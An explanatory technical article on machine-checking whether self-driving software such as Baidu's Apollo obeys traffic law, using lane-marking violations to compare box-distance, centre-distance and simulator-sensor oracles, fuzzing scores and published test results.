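# Checking by machine whether self-driving software obeys traffic rules, with lane-marking violations as the main case

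## What does it mean to check by machine that a car obeys traffic law?

Checking traffic-law compliance by machine means running a program over the record of a drive to determine whether the car broke a rule. An autonomous car's driving software, the complete program that turns sensor readings into steering, throttle and braking, has to follow the traffic law of the country where the car drives. United Nations Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping systems, explicitly requires this. Legal experts wrote the law in prose for human readers, so before a program can apply a rule such as "do not cross a double yellow line", somebody has to rewrite the rule as a condition on quantities in the record.

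Developers run too many tests for a legal expert to judge each one, according to a paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023). And self-driving software does break the law. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists recent cases, including lane-use and traffic-signal violations during a trial of Tesla's software in China, a Waymo driverless taxi that stopped illegally and obstructed emergency crews, and a Baidu robotaxi that stopped inside an intersection and caused long queues. The paper mentions no crash in these three cases, so a test that looked only for collisions would probably have missed them.

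### The driving software

Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, is a good example because it is among the systems researchers test most. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) called it the most popular commercial-grade open-source system. Researchers still choose it. For example, *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) counts Apollo's red-light, stop-sign and speeding violations.

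Apollo consists of modules, each of which passes its results to others. The table follows the descriptions in *BehAVExplor* (Cheng, Zhou and Xie, 2023), a paper on a test tool for Apollo, and in Apollo's documentation for the old version 3.0.

| Module | Takes in | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | GPS, motion-sensor and lidar (laser scanner) readings | The car's own position |
| Perception | Camera images, lidar points, radar signals | Nearby vehicles and pedestrians, the state of traffic lights |
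| Prediction | The perceived objects and the car's position | A likely path for each object |
| Routing | Start and destination | The lanes to follow |
| Planning | Predicted paths, traffic lights, route, the car's position and status | A trajectory: where the car should be at each coming moment |
| Control | The trajectory | Steering, throttle and brake commands |

The modules also query a detailed road map as needed, though the map is not itself a step in this chain. For example, traffic-light detection uses the car's position and the map to work out when and where to look for a light in the camera image. Newer versions keep the same basic structure. *Moving Forward* (2024), a review of driving software and hardware, describes the planning module of Apollo 9.0 as combining the other modules' results with the map.

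A car can cross a line for several reasons. The planning module may draw a trajectory across it, the control module may follow a good trajectory badly, or the localization module may place the car half a metre from where it really is. A check on the finished drive detects the violation in each case but doesn't identify the cause. Because it doesn't need to tell the modules apart, it also works on end-to-end systems, which *MoDitector* (2025) describes as using a single deep-learning model to turn sensor data directly into control commands. In a study by Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), *From Research to Practice*, practitioners at a carmaker rated twelve open questions about testing, and the two with the highest ratings both concerned end-to-end software.

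### A test drive in simulation

Road tests are expensive and rarely produce the dangerous situations that matter most. So most checking starts in a simulator, a program that computes the road, the traffic and the physics of the car. The tester supplies a scenario that specifies the road, the weather, the signals, the task of the car under test and the behaviour of all other road users. Researchers call the car under test the ego vehicle. The other vehicles, which the test program controls, are called NPC vehicles, after the "non-player characters" of video games. During the test, the simulator sends sensor data to the driving software, receives control commands back, and moves the ego vehicle accordingly.

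The review *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) found that CARLA was the most common simulator, used in 45 studies. Many tests of Apollo ran on LGSVL, a simulator its maker has since discontinued. According to *DriveTester* (2024), most published test methods leave out the perception module because of the delay between simulator and software. Such tests cover routing, prediction, planning and control, but they cannot reveal a failure to detect a red light. Companies therefore treat simulation as one source of evidence among several. In interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026), practitioners at nine companies said they use simulation for large numbers of runs and for rare or hazardous situations. They then use proving grounds to test real sensors and vehicles, and public roads to test whatever the simulation did not represent.

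Each run produces a trace, a time-stamped record of what every vehicle did. In the format of Cheng and colleagues, each frame holds the time and each vehicle's centre position, heading, speed and acceleration. Here is an invented trace for an ego vehicle driving east, with acceleration left out. Position is in metres east and north of a fixed point, and a heading of 0° means due east.

| Time (s) | East (m) | North (m) | Heading | Speed (m/s) |
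|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 100.0 | 20.0 | 0° | 13.0 |
| 0.5 | 106.6 | 20.0 | 0° | 13.5 |
| 1.0 | 113.6 | 20.0 | 0° | 14.2 |
| 1.5 | 120.6 | 20.0 | 0° | 13.8 |
| 2.0 | 127.4 | 20.0 | 0° | 13.4 |

A test oracle is a rule that takes a trace and returns pass or fail. A simple speed-limit oracle returns pass if the speed in every row is no higher than the limit of the lane the car is in. Suppose the limit is 50 km/h. The trace gives speeds in metres per second, so the limit converts to 50 ÷ 3.6, or 13.89 m/s. Only the row at 1.0 second exceeds it, at 14.2 m/s, but one such row is enough for the oracle to return fail.

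The car was about 1 km/h over the limit for perhaps half a second. Few police officers would act on that, but the check counts it as a violation unless the tester writes in a tolerance. The check could also miss a short peak in speed, because the trace records nothing between rows. The position columns matter even though the rule is about speed, because the limit depends on the lane. If a 30 km/h zone (8.33 m/s) began at 125 metres east, the last row would be a far worse violation than the one at 1.0 second.

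Other rules need the car's outline as well as its centre. The usual approximation is a bounding box, a rectangle with the vehicle's length and width, placed at the recorded position and turned to the recorded heading. The heading matters because rotating a car 4.8 metres long and 2 metres wide by 5° about its centre moves its front corner about 20 centimetres sideways, although its position in the trace stays the same. *TerraZero* (2026), a driving simulator, detects collisions by testing whether two such boxes overlap, and detects a car leaving the road by comparing its outline with the road edge. Its red-light rule also depends on movement over time. A violation counts only when the path that the car sweeps out crosses the stop line while the light is red, so a car that waits at the line and leaves on green does not break the rule.

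### Where the lane markings come from

The trace doesn't record where the lane markings are, so a lane-marking check gets their positions from a detailed road map, often called an HD map. Apollo Map Studio's *Proto Schema*, the reference page of a third-party editor for Apollo's maps, describes the file format. Each lane has a left and a right boundary. Each boundary has a curve, stored as a series of points in metres, and a marking type: dotted yellow, dotted white, solid yellow, solid white, double yellow, curb or unknown. The lane also includes its speed limit in metres per second.

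A boundary's type can change along its length. Apollo Map Studio's *Drawing lanes* explains that a boundary holds a list of distances with the type that starts at each, so a line can, for example, be dotted white for its first 80 metres and solid white after that. A check that read only the first entry would treat the whole line as one that cars may cross.

Map formats store the same lane markings in different ways. Apollo's format has one value for a double yellow line. CARLA's source code lists "double solid" as a type and stores the colour separately, with further types for double lines that are solid on one side and broken on the other. The Open Simulation Interface (OSI), an industry standard for exchanging simulation data, has no type for double lines. Instead, each lane records its own side of the line, according to OSI's *Struct LaneBoundary::Classification*. A check written for one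 format therefore needs translating before it runs on another, and the translation could easily lose the difference between a double line and a single one.

Unknown markings also require a choice. Lanelet2, another widely used map format, takes the cautious option. Its *Tagging Linestrings* states that if the software cannot determine a line's type, it assumes that changing lanes there is not possible. This is sensible for a planner, but an oracle that does the same could fail a car for crossing a legal dashed line that somebody forgot to label. Either way, the check uses the line stored in the map, so if a road crew has repainted the street since the survey, the verdict applies to the old markings.

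### Why "no collision, destination reached" is not enough

Many test tools have used a much simpler oracle, under which the ego vehicle passes if it reaches its destination without hitting anything. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) call this oracle weak in their paper on *LawBreaker*, a tool that tests driving software against whole articles of traffic law. They point out that a car could run the red light at every junction and still pass if it happened to meet nobody.

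*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of planners in simulations built around 34 traffic signs, each with an automatic checker. The eight standard planners reached their destination in 51 to 74% of runs, but they both reached it and obeyed the sign in only 2.9 to 9.0%. CaRL, the planner that arrived most often, had the lowest rate of doing both.

Those percentages do not describe robotaxis on ordinary streets, because the standard planners had no explicit information about the signs and the researchers designed the scenarios to tempt them to break the rules. In the routing tests, for example, the forbidden road is the shorter way to the destination. The figures do show that the usual measures reveal little about legality. Collision rate was the best indicator. Across nine planners (the eight plus a retrained one), those that crashed less also tended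 to score higher on obeying the rules and arriving, with a rank correlation of −0.93. But for routing rules such as one-way streets and forbidden turns, the correlation was close to zero, which makes sense because a car can drive the wrong way down an empty street without hitting anything.

Legality alone would also be a poor oracle, since a parked car never breaks the speed limit. When Smirnova and colleagues retrained one planner on examples of lawful driving, it violated the sign in only 3.4% of runs, but in another 24.7% it obeyed the sign and never reached its destination. A useful test therefore combines conditions. Cheng and colleagues require that the ego vehicle not touch another vehicle, not touch an illegal line (one the test forbids it to touch or cross, such as a double yellow line or a curb), and finish close to its destination.

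### One specification, three uses

Once a rule exists in a form that a program can evaluate, engineers can use it to grade tests, monitor a car on the road, or build it into the planning module so that the software avoids violations. The information available differs between these uses, even if the condition being checked is the same.

Checking is easiest after a test has finished, because the oracle has the whole trace and, in simulation, exact values. For example, Sun and colleagues wrote a rule for yellow lights that requires a car still far enough from the stop line to come almost to a standstill within three time steps. The oracle can check this rule using the next three steps of the trace.

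A monitor on the road doesn't have later rows of data, so it has to wait for them or give a provisional answer. It also depends on the car's own sensors. If the perception module classifies a yellow light as green, a monitor that relies on the same module will miss the violation too. Jian and colleagues installed a monitor of this kind in vehicles for field testing, where it checked compliance in real time.

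Inside the planning module, the rule applies to a trajectory that the car has not driven yet. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes the main options. The planner can treat the rule as a hard limit, so that it never considers a trajectory across a solid line. It can penalise a breach and weigh that penalty against others. Or it can rule out whole manoeuvres beforehand, for example by disabling lane changes for overtaking in a no-passing zone. When Smirnova and colleagues gave CaRL explicit constraints for the signs in their tests, the share of runs in which it obeyed the signs and reached its destination rose from 2.9% to 80.0%.

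A planner and a test oracle that use the same specification share its mistakes. If somebody enters a limit of 50 km/h as 50 metres per second, the planner can drive at 100 km/h and the oracle will pass it.

### Fuzzing

An oracle still needs drives to check, and most ordinary drives contain no violation. Fuzzing is automatic testing that keeps altering scenarios in search of failures. In the version by Cheng and colleagues, the program picks a promising scenario from a collection, changes the routes and speeds of the NPC vehicles, runs the result in the simulator and evaluates the trace. If the ego vehicle fails, the program saves the scenario as a finding. If not, it keeps the scenario for further alteration only when the ego vehicle behaved in a new way or came closer to a violation than before. It repeats these steps until time runs out. Each run takes seconds to tens of seconds, so trying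 scenarios at random wastes a lot of computing. The method can also produce strange traffic, and some of the practitioners whom Song and colleagues consulted doubted that scenarios from certain automatic search methods were realistic. To guide the search, the oracle has to measure how close the car came to a violation as well as report pass or fail. For illegal lines, an obvious choice is the distance between the car's bounding box and the line.

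## How is "do not cross a double yellow line or a curb" turned into a distance test?

Cheng and colleagues use exactly this distance. At each frame of the trace, they measure the shortest distance from the ego vehicle's bounding box to every illegal line in the test area. From the whole drive they keep only the smallest value:

D = min d(Bₜ, l), over all frames t and all illegal lines l

Here Bₜ is the box at frame t, l is an illegal line, and d is the shortest distance between the two. The ego vehicle breaks the rule if D = 0, meaning its box touches an illegal line in at least one frame. The formula has no exceptions, so a car also fails the test if it crosses such a line where the law would allow it.

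### From map and trace to a distance

The program first selects the lines on the map that a car must not cross. With Apollo's marking types, it could select every boundary whose type is double yellow or curb. The tester has to decide whether to include other types, such as single solid lines. Because the map stores each line as a series of points, the program treats it as a chain of straight segments.

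Next, the program calculates the positions of the car's corners from its centre, its length L, its width W and its heading θ, measured anticlockwise from east. The front corners are L/2 ahead of the centre, in the direction (cos θ, sin θ), and the rear corners are L/2 behind it. The left corners are also W/2 to the left of the centre, in the direction (−sin θ, cos θ), and the right corners are W/2 to the right.

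Take a car 5 metres long and 2 metres wide, with its centre at 100.0 metres east and 20.0 metres north. It is heading 10° left of due east. A double yellow line runs due east at 21.2 metres north, so the car's centre is 1.2 metres from the line.

| Corner | East (m) | North (m) | Distance short of the line (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front left | 102.29 | 21.42 | −0.22 |
| Rear left | 97.36 | 20.55 | 0.65 |
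| Front right | 102.64 | 19.45 | 1.75 |
| Rear right | 97.71 | 18.58 | 2.62 |

The front left corner is 22 centimetres over the line. The part of the car beyond the line is a long thin triangle that includes about 1.3 metres of the car's left side.

The program then computes the distance from the rectangle to each segment. If an end of the segment lies inside the rectangle, or the segment crosses one of the rectangle's sides, the distance is zero. Otherwise, the shortest distance can always be measured from a corner of the rectangle or an end of the segment. The program therefore only has to measure from the four corners to the segment and from the two ends to the rectangle, and take the smallest of the six results.

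Skipping the overlap check would be a serious bug. In the example, the car is on the line but its nearest corner is 0.22 metres away, so a program that checked only the corners would report that distance as clearance. The program also needs to check the ends of the segments, because the tip of a traffic island can poke into the side of a car between its front and rear corners.

Finally, the program takes the minimum over all segments and frames. A 30-second run at ten frames per second has 300 frames, so a test area with 500 segments requires 150,000 small calculations, which take little computation compared with running the simulator.

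### Measuring from the centre of the car

*DynnPC* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2024), a paper on another fuzzing tool for Apollo, uses simpler geometry that doesn't need the car's heading or corners. The test measures the distance from the centre of the ego vehicle to the line, and the car fails if this distance ever drops below half the width of its bounding box. The choice of lines also differs slightly, with yellow lines and edge lines given as examples of illegal lines.

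This centre test in effect replaces the box with a circle around the car's centre, with a radius of half the car's width. The circle touches the two long sides of the box and lies entirely inside it, so any line that enters the circle has also entered the box. A car that fails the centre test therefore always fails the box test. But a car can pass the centre test and still fail the box test, because the circle leaves out the front and rear of the car, including all four corners.

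In the example above, the car's centre is 1.2 metres from the line and half its width is 1 metre. The car passes the centre test but fails the box test.

For a long straight line at an angle θ to the car's heading, the box reaches this far towards the line from its centre:

reach = (L/2) sin θ + (W/2) cos θ

With θ = 10° this gives 0.43 + 0.98 = 1.42 metres, after rounding. The centre test misses the crossing whenever the centre stays between 1 metre and 1.42 metres from the line. The same formula gives the blind spot at other angles:

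| Angle to the line | Reach of the box (m) | Deepest crossing the centre test can miss (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 5° | 1.21 | 0.21 |
| 10° | 1.42 | 0.42 |
| 20° | 1.79 | 0.79 |
| 30° | 2.12 | 1.12 |

The centre test can miss deeper crossings when the vehicle is longer. For a bus 12 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, it can miss a crossing about 1 metre deep when the bus is at an angle of only 10° to the line.

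How much this matters depends on what the car does next. At 10 m/s and an angle of 10°, a car moves sideways toward the line at about 1.7 m/s. If it keeps going, its centre comes within 1 metre of the line about a quarter of a second after its front corner touches, and the car then fails both tests. So the centre test should catch nearly every car that drifts or steers right across the line. It is likely to miss a car that clips the line with a front corner and then straightens, or one whose rear corner swings out over a curb in a tight turn.

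The box test may not give the better verdict in those cases. If the axles of the 5-metre car are 1.4 metres in front of and behind its centre, and the outer edges of its tyres are 0.9 metres from its midline, the same formula gives the front tyre a reach of 1.13 metres. In the example, the tyre then stays 7 centimetres clear of the double yellow line, although the bodywork hangs over it. To check whether the tyres touch the paint, a tester could run the box test with a smaller rectangle drawn around the tyres. This may well be the better choice for a curb, since a bumper can pass harmlessly above a curb that would damage a wheel. For a painted line, which part of the car counts depends on the law.

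### An event from the simulator

The tester can also leave the geometric calculations to the simulator. *SimADFuzz* (Yang, Zhou and Chen, 2024) detects crossings of solid lines with the lane-invasion sensor, a virtual sensor built into the CARLA simulator. Each time the vehicle crosses a lane marking, the sensor reports an event and lists the markings crossed. The test program then only has to check whether any of them is of a forbidden type.

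According to CARLA's *Sensors reference*, the sensor considers the space between the wheels, but the source code uses the corners of the bounding box. At each simulator step, the code compares the position of each of the four corners with its position one step earlier. *LaneCrossingCalculator.cpp*, the file that decides what counts as a crossing, looks up the lanes nearest to the old and new positions. If a corner has moved from one lane into another, the code returns the marking on the side the corner moved towards. It handles a corner that leaves or enters the road similarly.

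Several kinds of crossing produce no event:

- The code returns nothing inside junctions.
- It also returns nothing if the old and new positions belong to different roads or to different sections of one road. A comment in the code marks this case as still to be handled.
- A car that starts the test on top of a line has not crossed anything yet, so it can stay there without causing an event.

The gap at junctions is a problem because Cheng and colleagues found a fault in which Apollo turned left too sharply and then drove on with the car on the yellow line. If the car's corners cross the line as it leaves the junction, the sensor could easily report no violation. The box test would fail the car in every frame in which it was on the line.

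One crossing can also trigger the sensor several times. If the car in the example continued at 10 m/s and 10°, its rear left corner would cross the line half a second after the front left corner, and the two right-hand corners would follow. Each corner would trigger a separate event, and so would the return to the original lane, so counting events would exaggerate the number of violations. Yang and colleagues count only unique violations, using thresholds of 10 seconds and 30 metres to decide whether two violations differ in time or place. That should merge most repeats from a single crossing.

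The main drawback of an event for fuzzing is that it contains no distance. A car that passes 2 centimetres from a double yellow line and a car that stays in the middle of its lane both produce no event. Yang and colleagues instead guide their search with the smallest distance between the ego vehicle and other vehicles, the number of unique violations so far, a model that rates the shape of the route, and a neural network that predicts the probability of a violation. None of these directly measures the distance to a line, although the network may pick up some of that information from the positions in its training data.

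### Using the distance to guide the search

In the method of Cheng and colleagues, the distance D that decides between pass and fail is also part of the score that guides the fuzzer. The score of a scenario is the sum of three terms, and lower is better:

- the smallest distance in metres between the ego vehicle and any NPC vehicle
- the smallest distance in metres between the ego vehicle and any illegal line
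- 10 minus the distance in metres between the ego vehicle's final position and its destination, or zero if this is negative

A car that stops exactly at its destination adds 10 to the score, and one that ends 10 metres or more away adds nothing. An altered scenario counts as closer to a violation if it scores lower than the scenario it came from.

When these distances are added together, a change in the distance to other vehicles can hide a near violation of a line. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a 2-metre car in the middle has only 0.75 metres of space on each side, while its distance to other vehicles can vary by tens of metres. Suppose that in the original scenario the nearest vehicle came within 12 metres, the nearest illegal line was 0.75 metres away and the car reached its destination. The score is 12 + 0.75 + 10 = 22.75. In the altered scenario the car came within 5 centimetres of the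 line, but the nearest vehicle stayed 14 metres away, so the score is 14 + 0.05 + 10 = 24.05. The fuzzer would rank the altered scenario as worse and, unless the car's behaviour was new, drop it even though it almost produced a line violation. Dividing each distance by its usual range would reduce the problem, as would a separate search for line violations. Lu and colleagues use the same unweighted sum in their tool and explain that they don't intend it to reflect how severe the different violations are.

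Taking the minimum over the whole drive can also hide progress. If every run starts with the car parked 10 centimetres from a curb, D can never be more than 10 centimetres. If the car later gets as close as 15 centimetres to a double yellow line, D doesn't change. The tester can avoid this by leaving out the first few seconds or by keeping a separate minimum for each line.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of guidance works. Cheng and colleagues ran a version of their tool without the preference for new behaviour, so it relied on the violation score and each scenario's past record of failures. It found more line violations than random testing in all four of their road settings. In left turns, it averaged 33.0 per 12-hour run, compared with 7.6 for random testing. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the distance, because part of the improvement may come from the record of failures.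 The effect of the line term is even harder to separate, because the violation score also includes the other two terms.

A newer paper, *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025), describes a tool that searches for failures close to simulated near misses in general. The tool computes possible future states of the ego vehicle to identify moments that could have gone wrong, then makes small changes to the scenario around each one. It exposed about 129% more failures than a random approach and was 2.49 times as fast, which supports the idea of searching near almost-failures. But the tool forecasts where the car could end up, which a fuzzer can't determine from the distance to the nearest line alone. A car travelling steadily 20 centimetres from a curb is probably in less danger than one that is 50 centimetres away and steering towards it.

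### When the distance reaches zero

A distance can't be less than zero, so D is 0 for every violation. Cheng and colleagues also found that Apollo sometimes overtook by driving along the oncoming lane, even though the neighbouring lane in its own direction was empty. This drive gets D = 0, and so does one in which a front corner just touches the line.

Both the box test and the centre test can also miss a car that is driving on the wrong side of the road. Once a car is completely across a double yellow line, its box no longer touches the line. In the middle of a 3.5-metre oncoming lane, a 2-metre car has 0.75 metres of clearance, the same as in its own lane. The box test normally catches an overtaking car because the car straddles the line as it crosses. But a car that turns out of a junction directly into the oncoming lane may never touch the line. It could then drive against the traffic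 for the rest of the test with a value of D that indicates no violation.

A signed distance repairs both problems. Let h be the distance from the centre of the car to the line, counted as positive on the side where the car belongs and negative on the other side. For a long straight line, the signed distance is h minus the reach of the box:

s = h − (L/2) sin θ − (W/2) cos θ

Above zero, s is the ordinary clearance. Below zero, it measures how far the box extends over the line. The car in the example has s = 1.20 − 1.42 = −0.22 metres. Here it is next to two other invented drives:

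| Drive | Ordinary distance D (m) | Lowest signed distance (m) | Time over the line (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A front corner brushes the line | 0 | −0.05 | 0.3 |
| The car in the example clips the line and straightens up | 0 | −0.22 | 0.8 |
| The car overtakes in the middle of the oncoming lane | 0 | −2.75 | 6.0 |

A car that turned straight into the oncoming lane would also get −2.75 metres, for as long as it stayed there.

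The drawback is that the program must determine which side the car belongs on. This is easy on a straight road but harder near junctions, where lines end and a car may lawfully turn left through the gap between two of them. A program that extended each line past its end would count this turn as a crossing. One solution is to use only the lines beside the lanes that the car may currently occupy. Another is to ignore individual lines and measure how far the box extends outside those lanes.

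*Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) uses a signed distance to test neural networks that keep a car in its lane. This score is highest when the car is in the middle of its lane, falls as the car approaches the side, and becomes negative when the car goes out of bounds. The search varies the road's shape and includes no other traffic. It groups roads by number of turns and curvature, and keeps the road with the lowest score for each combination. Once a road's score is negative, the search stops replacing that road, so it doesn't look for a worse failure.

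Cheng and colleagues make a similar choice, since their fuzzer stops altering a scenario once it fails. If the goal is only to find violations, a score that stays at zero has little downside. Measuring depth is useful when developers have hundreds of failed runs and want to see the worst first, or when the search is meant to turn a slight touch of the line into a more serious violation.

Depth alone does not distinguish a sudden swerve from a long drive with two wheels over the line, so it helps to record duration too. Foretellix's *Lane Departure*, the documentation of a commercial checker, describes a design that does this. When the vehicle leaves its lane, the checker starts an interval during which it measures speed, acceleration and distance from the boundary. At the end it classifies the outcome, for example as a return to the lane. It also separates intended lane changes and turns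 from unintended departures. Yang and colleagues' tool requires some violations, such as speeding, to last for a set time before they count, but it counts a lane crossing at once.

Depth and duration can be combined by multiplying the depth in each frame by the time between frames and adding up the results. A car that overtakes into oncoming traffic and spends 6 seconds 2.75 metres over the line scores 16.5 metre-seconds, while a car with one corner 5 centimetres over for 0.3 seconds scores at most 0.015. This sum is easy to explain, but a car that sits for ten minutes with a corner 5 centimetres over the line would score 30 metre-seconds and rank above the overtaking car. Formal logics have a related measure called the robustness value.

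### How sampling, position and map errors change the result

The box test checks whether a distance is exactly zero, so an error of a few centimetres can change the verdict. One source of error is the time between frames. If a car swings out towards a line and back, its closest point may fall between two frames. With a sideways acceleration a and a time Δt between frames, the test can miss a crossing up to a·Δt²/8 deep. For a brisk swerve at 2 m/s², that is 2.5 millimetres at the ten frames per second that Lu and colleagues use, and less than 1 millimetre at the 20 frames per second that Yang and colleagues use. At two frames per second, it would be about 6 centimetres.

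Sampling matters more when a test checks whether a single point is on a line. The red-light rule of Lu and colleagues requires a frame in which the signal is red, the car is moving, and the distance from its centre to the stop line is zero. At 10 m/s and ten frames per second, the centre moves 1 metre between frames, so a recorded frame would almost never have it exactly on the stop line. Their tool still detected Apollo running a red light, which suggests that the code allows some tolerance or checks positions between frames. Checking the swept path, as TerraZero does, avoids the problem.

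Position errors hardly matter to the oracle in simulation, because the simulator sets the car's exact position. The size and placement of the box can still be slightly wrong. A width that is 10 centimetres too large moves the side of the box 5 centimetres closer to the line. A length that is 20 centimetres too large moves the nearest corner less than 2 centimetres closer when the car is at 10° to the line. Placement errors can come from the code. CARLA's lane-invasion sensor, for example, adds the offset between a vehicle's reference point and the centre of its box without rotating that offset to match the vehicle's heading. A 5-centimetre offset can therefore put the corners up to 10 centimetres out of place. Cheng and colleagues accept a car that stops within 1 metre of its destination, to allow for simulator errors such as those in vehicle lengths, but their line rule has no tolerance.

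The driving software may also get more accurate position data in simulation than it would on the road. According to CARLA's documentation, its simulated satellite positioning sensor has no noise by default. Unless the tester adds noise, satellite positioning errors will never cause software that relies on this sensor to cross a line.

On a real road, the oracle must use measured positions, and taking the minimum distance over all frames makes it very sensitive to noise. Suppose the sideways error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and the car is actually 30 centimetres clear of the line. The car has about a 0.14% chance of appearing to touch the line in any one frame, but a 33% chance of appearing to touch it at least once in 300 frames if the errors are independent. Real position errors tend to persist from one frame to the next, so the true figure would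 probably be lower, but longer drives still produce more false alarms. Each degree of heading error adds about 4 centimetres of sideways error at the front corners of a 5-metre car.

Errors in the map, by contrast, are the same on every drive, so they don't average out. Some occur because the map stores a curved line as a series of points joined by straight segments. If the points are a distance c apart and the curve has radius R, the segment is up to c²/(8R) away from the real line. On a curve with a radius of 20 metres, points 5 metres apart give an error of almost 16 centimetres, and points 1 metre apart reduce it to less than 1 centimetre.

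Painted lines also have a width, which a map may not record. ASAM's *Road markings*, part of the OpenDRIVE map standard that CARLA uses, provides fields for a line's width and its sideways offset from the edge of the lane, but the width is optional. If a double yellow line has two stripes and a gap, each 10 centimetres wide, its near edge is 15 centimetres closer to the car than its middle. A test that measures to the middle will therefore pass a car whose tyres cover the whole near stripe but stop short of the middle.

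In simulation, the map data may also disagree with the road the simulator draws. CARLA's documentation warns that its sensor can then report crossings of invisible lines. The opposite error is harder to notice. If the driving software and the oracle use the same wrong map, the car can cross the actual painted line on the street and still pass the test.

A tester can allow for these errors with a tolerance, for example by failing a car only if it is more than 20 centimetres over the line. The tester then needs a signed distance or a smaller box, because the ordinary distance is already zero when the car first touches the line. Requiring the crossing to last for several frames reduces the effect of random noise but does not correct for a misplaced line. Every tolerance also lets some real crossings through. With a limit of 20 centimetres, the car in the example would still fail, but only by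 2 centimetres.

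## What have line-crossing tests found in driving software?

In 2023, Cheng and colleagues applied their box test to Apollo 6.0 in the LGSVL simulator. They tested four situations: going straight or turning left at a junction without traffic lights, and following a lane or changing lanes on a four-lane road. In each situation, they compared their own tool, BehAVExplor, with three alternatives. Random testing alters scenarios without guidance. AV-Fuzzer uses the distance between the ego vehicle and other vehicles to search for scenarios with a high risk of a safety violation. SAMOTA trains models to predict how a scenario will turn out, so it needs fewer simulator runs. Each method had five 12-hour runs in each situation, for a total of 960 hours of testing.

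The table gives the average number of line violations per 12-hour run.

| Situation | Random | AV-Fuzzer | SAMOTA | BehAVExplor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through a junction | 10.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 12.4 |
| Left turn | 7.6 | 18.4 | 14.2 | 27.0 |
| Following a lane | 3.0 | 6.0 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Changing lanes | 9.0 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 6.6 |

BehAVExplor found more line violations than random testing in three situations, but random testing found more in lane changes. Each average comes from only five runs and the paper doesn't report the spread, so the gaps between 12.4 and 10.0 and between 6.6 and 9.0 could easily be due to chance. The gap in left turns is much larger.

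BehAVExplor's preference for new behaviour probably explains part of its poor result in lane changes. Without that preference, the tool averaged 17.6 line violations there, almost twice as many as random testing. But most of these were repeats, which help a developer little in repairing the software. The tool found only 0.6 distinct line faults per run without the preference, compared with 1.0 with it and 1.2 for random testing.

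The paper reports counts of failed drives, not rates. In a later comparison by Lu and colleagues, BehAVExplor ran about 610 to 650 drives in 12 hours. If the 2023 runs were of similar size, Apollo crossed an illegal line in roughly 4% of the left-turn drives and 1% of the lane-change drives. These rates don't apply to ordinary streets, because the fuzzer searched for traffic that would make Apollo fail. BehAVExplor recorded more line violations than collisions in every situation except driving straight through a junction. In left turns, it averaged 27.0 line violations and 9.6 collisions.

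### The four faults

Cheng and colleagues sorted the failed drives by hand and found four distinct line-crossing faults. Three of them occurred when Apollo overtook or changed lanes:

- Apollo steered hard to pull out but too gently to straighten up again. The car drifted away from the middle of its new lane and drove along the edge line.
- Apollo turned sharply while accelerating hard and hit the edge line. Sometimes the car then stayed stuck between two lanes.
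- Apollo overtook through the oncoming lane, although the neighbouring lane in its own direction was empty.

The other fault occurred in left turns. When the car moved slowly with a relatively large steering angle, it hit the yellow line and kept driving on it after the turn.

A small steering error can put a car on the line in this way. A car with 2.8 metres between its axles needs a steering angle of about 10.6° to turn left through 90° at a radius of 15 metres. At 12°, the radius shrinks to 13.2 metres and the car comes out of the turn 1.8 metres too far to the left. With the 0.75 metres of clearance from the earlier examples, it ends up about 1.1 metres over the yellow line. A good controller would measure the growing error and steer less. Apollo's car stayed on the line even after the turn, which suggests that the correction was too weak or too late.

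Over all its runs, random testing found three of the four faults and missed only the slow straightening after overtaking. In this experiment, guidance therefore increased the number of line violations more than the variety of faults.

Lu and colleagues later tested Apollo 8.0 and again found the sharp left turn onto the yellow line, which they attribute to the control module. They also found two overtaking faults, which they attribute to planning. In one, Apollo drove on the road boundary to pass another vehicle. In the other, NPC vehicles blocked every lane it could have used, and Apollo crossed the yellow line instead of waiting. In the 2023 fault, by contrast, an empty lane was available.

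### Who caused the violation?

If an NPC vehicle suddenly cuts in, the ego vehicle may have to cross a line to avoid a crash. Developers learn little about their software from such a violation, so Lu and colleagues separately count ego-induced violations, those caused by the driving software rather than by another road user.

The DynNPC paper compares its own tool with four others on Apollo 8.0, using a four-lane straight road and a crossroad with traffic lights. The others are AV-Fuzzer; BehAVExplor; AutoFuzz, which uses a neural network to predict outcomes; and CRISCO, which builds scenarios from behaviour patterns in recorded traffic. Each tool again had five 12-hour runs per road.

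| Tool | Violations, straight road | Ego-induced, straight road | Ego-induced share, straight road | Ego-induced share, crossroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 245.8 | 36.6 | 14.89% | not run |
| AutoFuzz | 160.6 | 27.6 | 17.19% | 13.52% |
| CRISCO | 138.4 | 67.4 | 48.70% | 32.12% |
| BehAVExplor | 101.8 | 75.8 | 74.46% | 55.90% |
| DynNPC | 190.2 | 153.4 | 80.65% | 82.12% |

AV-Fuzzer reported the most violations on the straight road, but Apollo caused only about one in seven of them. Lu and colleagues say such low shares arise mainly because the older tools set the NPC vehicles' movements before the drive starts. If the ego vehicle then stops, an NPC vehicle may drive into the back of it. DynNPC sets the NPC vehicles' manoeuvres during the drive, in response to the ego vehicle and the traffic lights. Its NPC vehicles don't change lanes across solid lines, and by default they brake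 or change lanes in front of the ego vehicle only if they are at least 30 metres away from it.

The ego-induced share of violations depends heavily on the minimum distance setting. Averaged over the two roads, it was 35% at 20 metres, 81% at 30 metres and 95% at 40 metres. But the number of ego-induced violations fell from 141.9 per run at 20 metres to 78.6 at 40 metres. A tester can therefore raise the share by making the traffic gentler, but will find fewer of the software's own failures.

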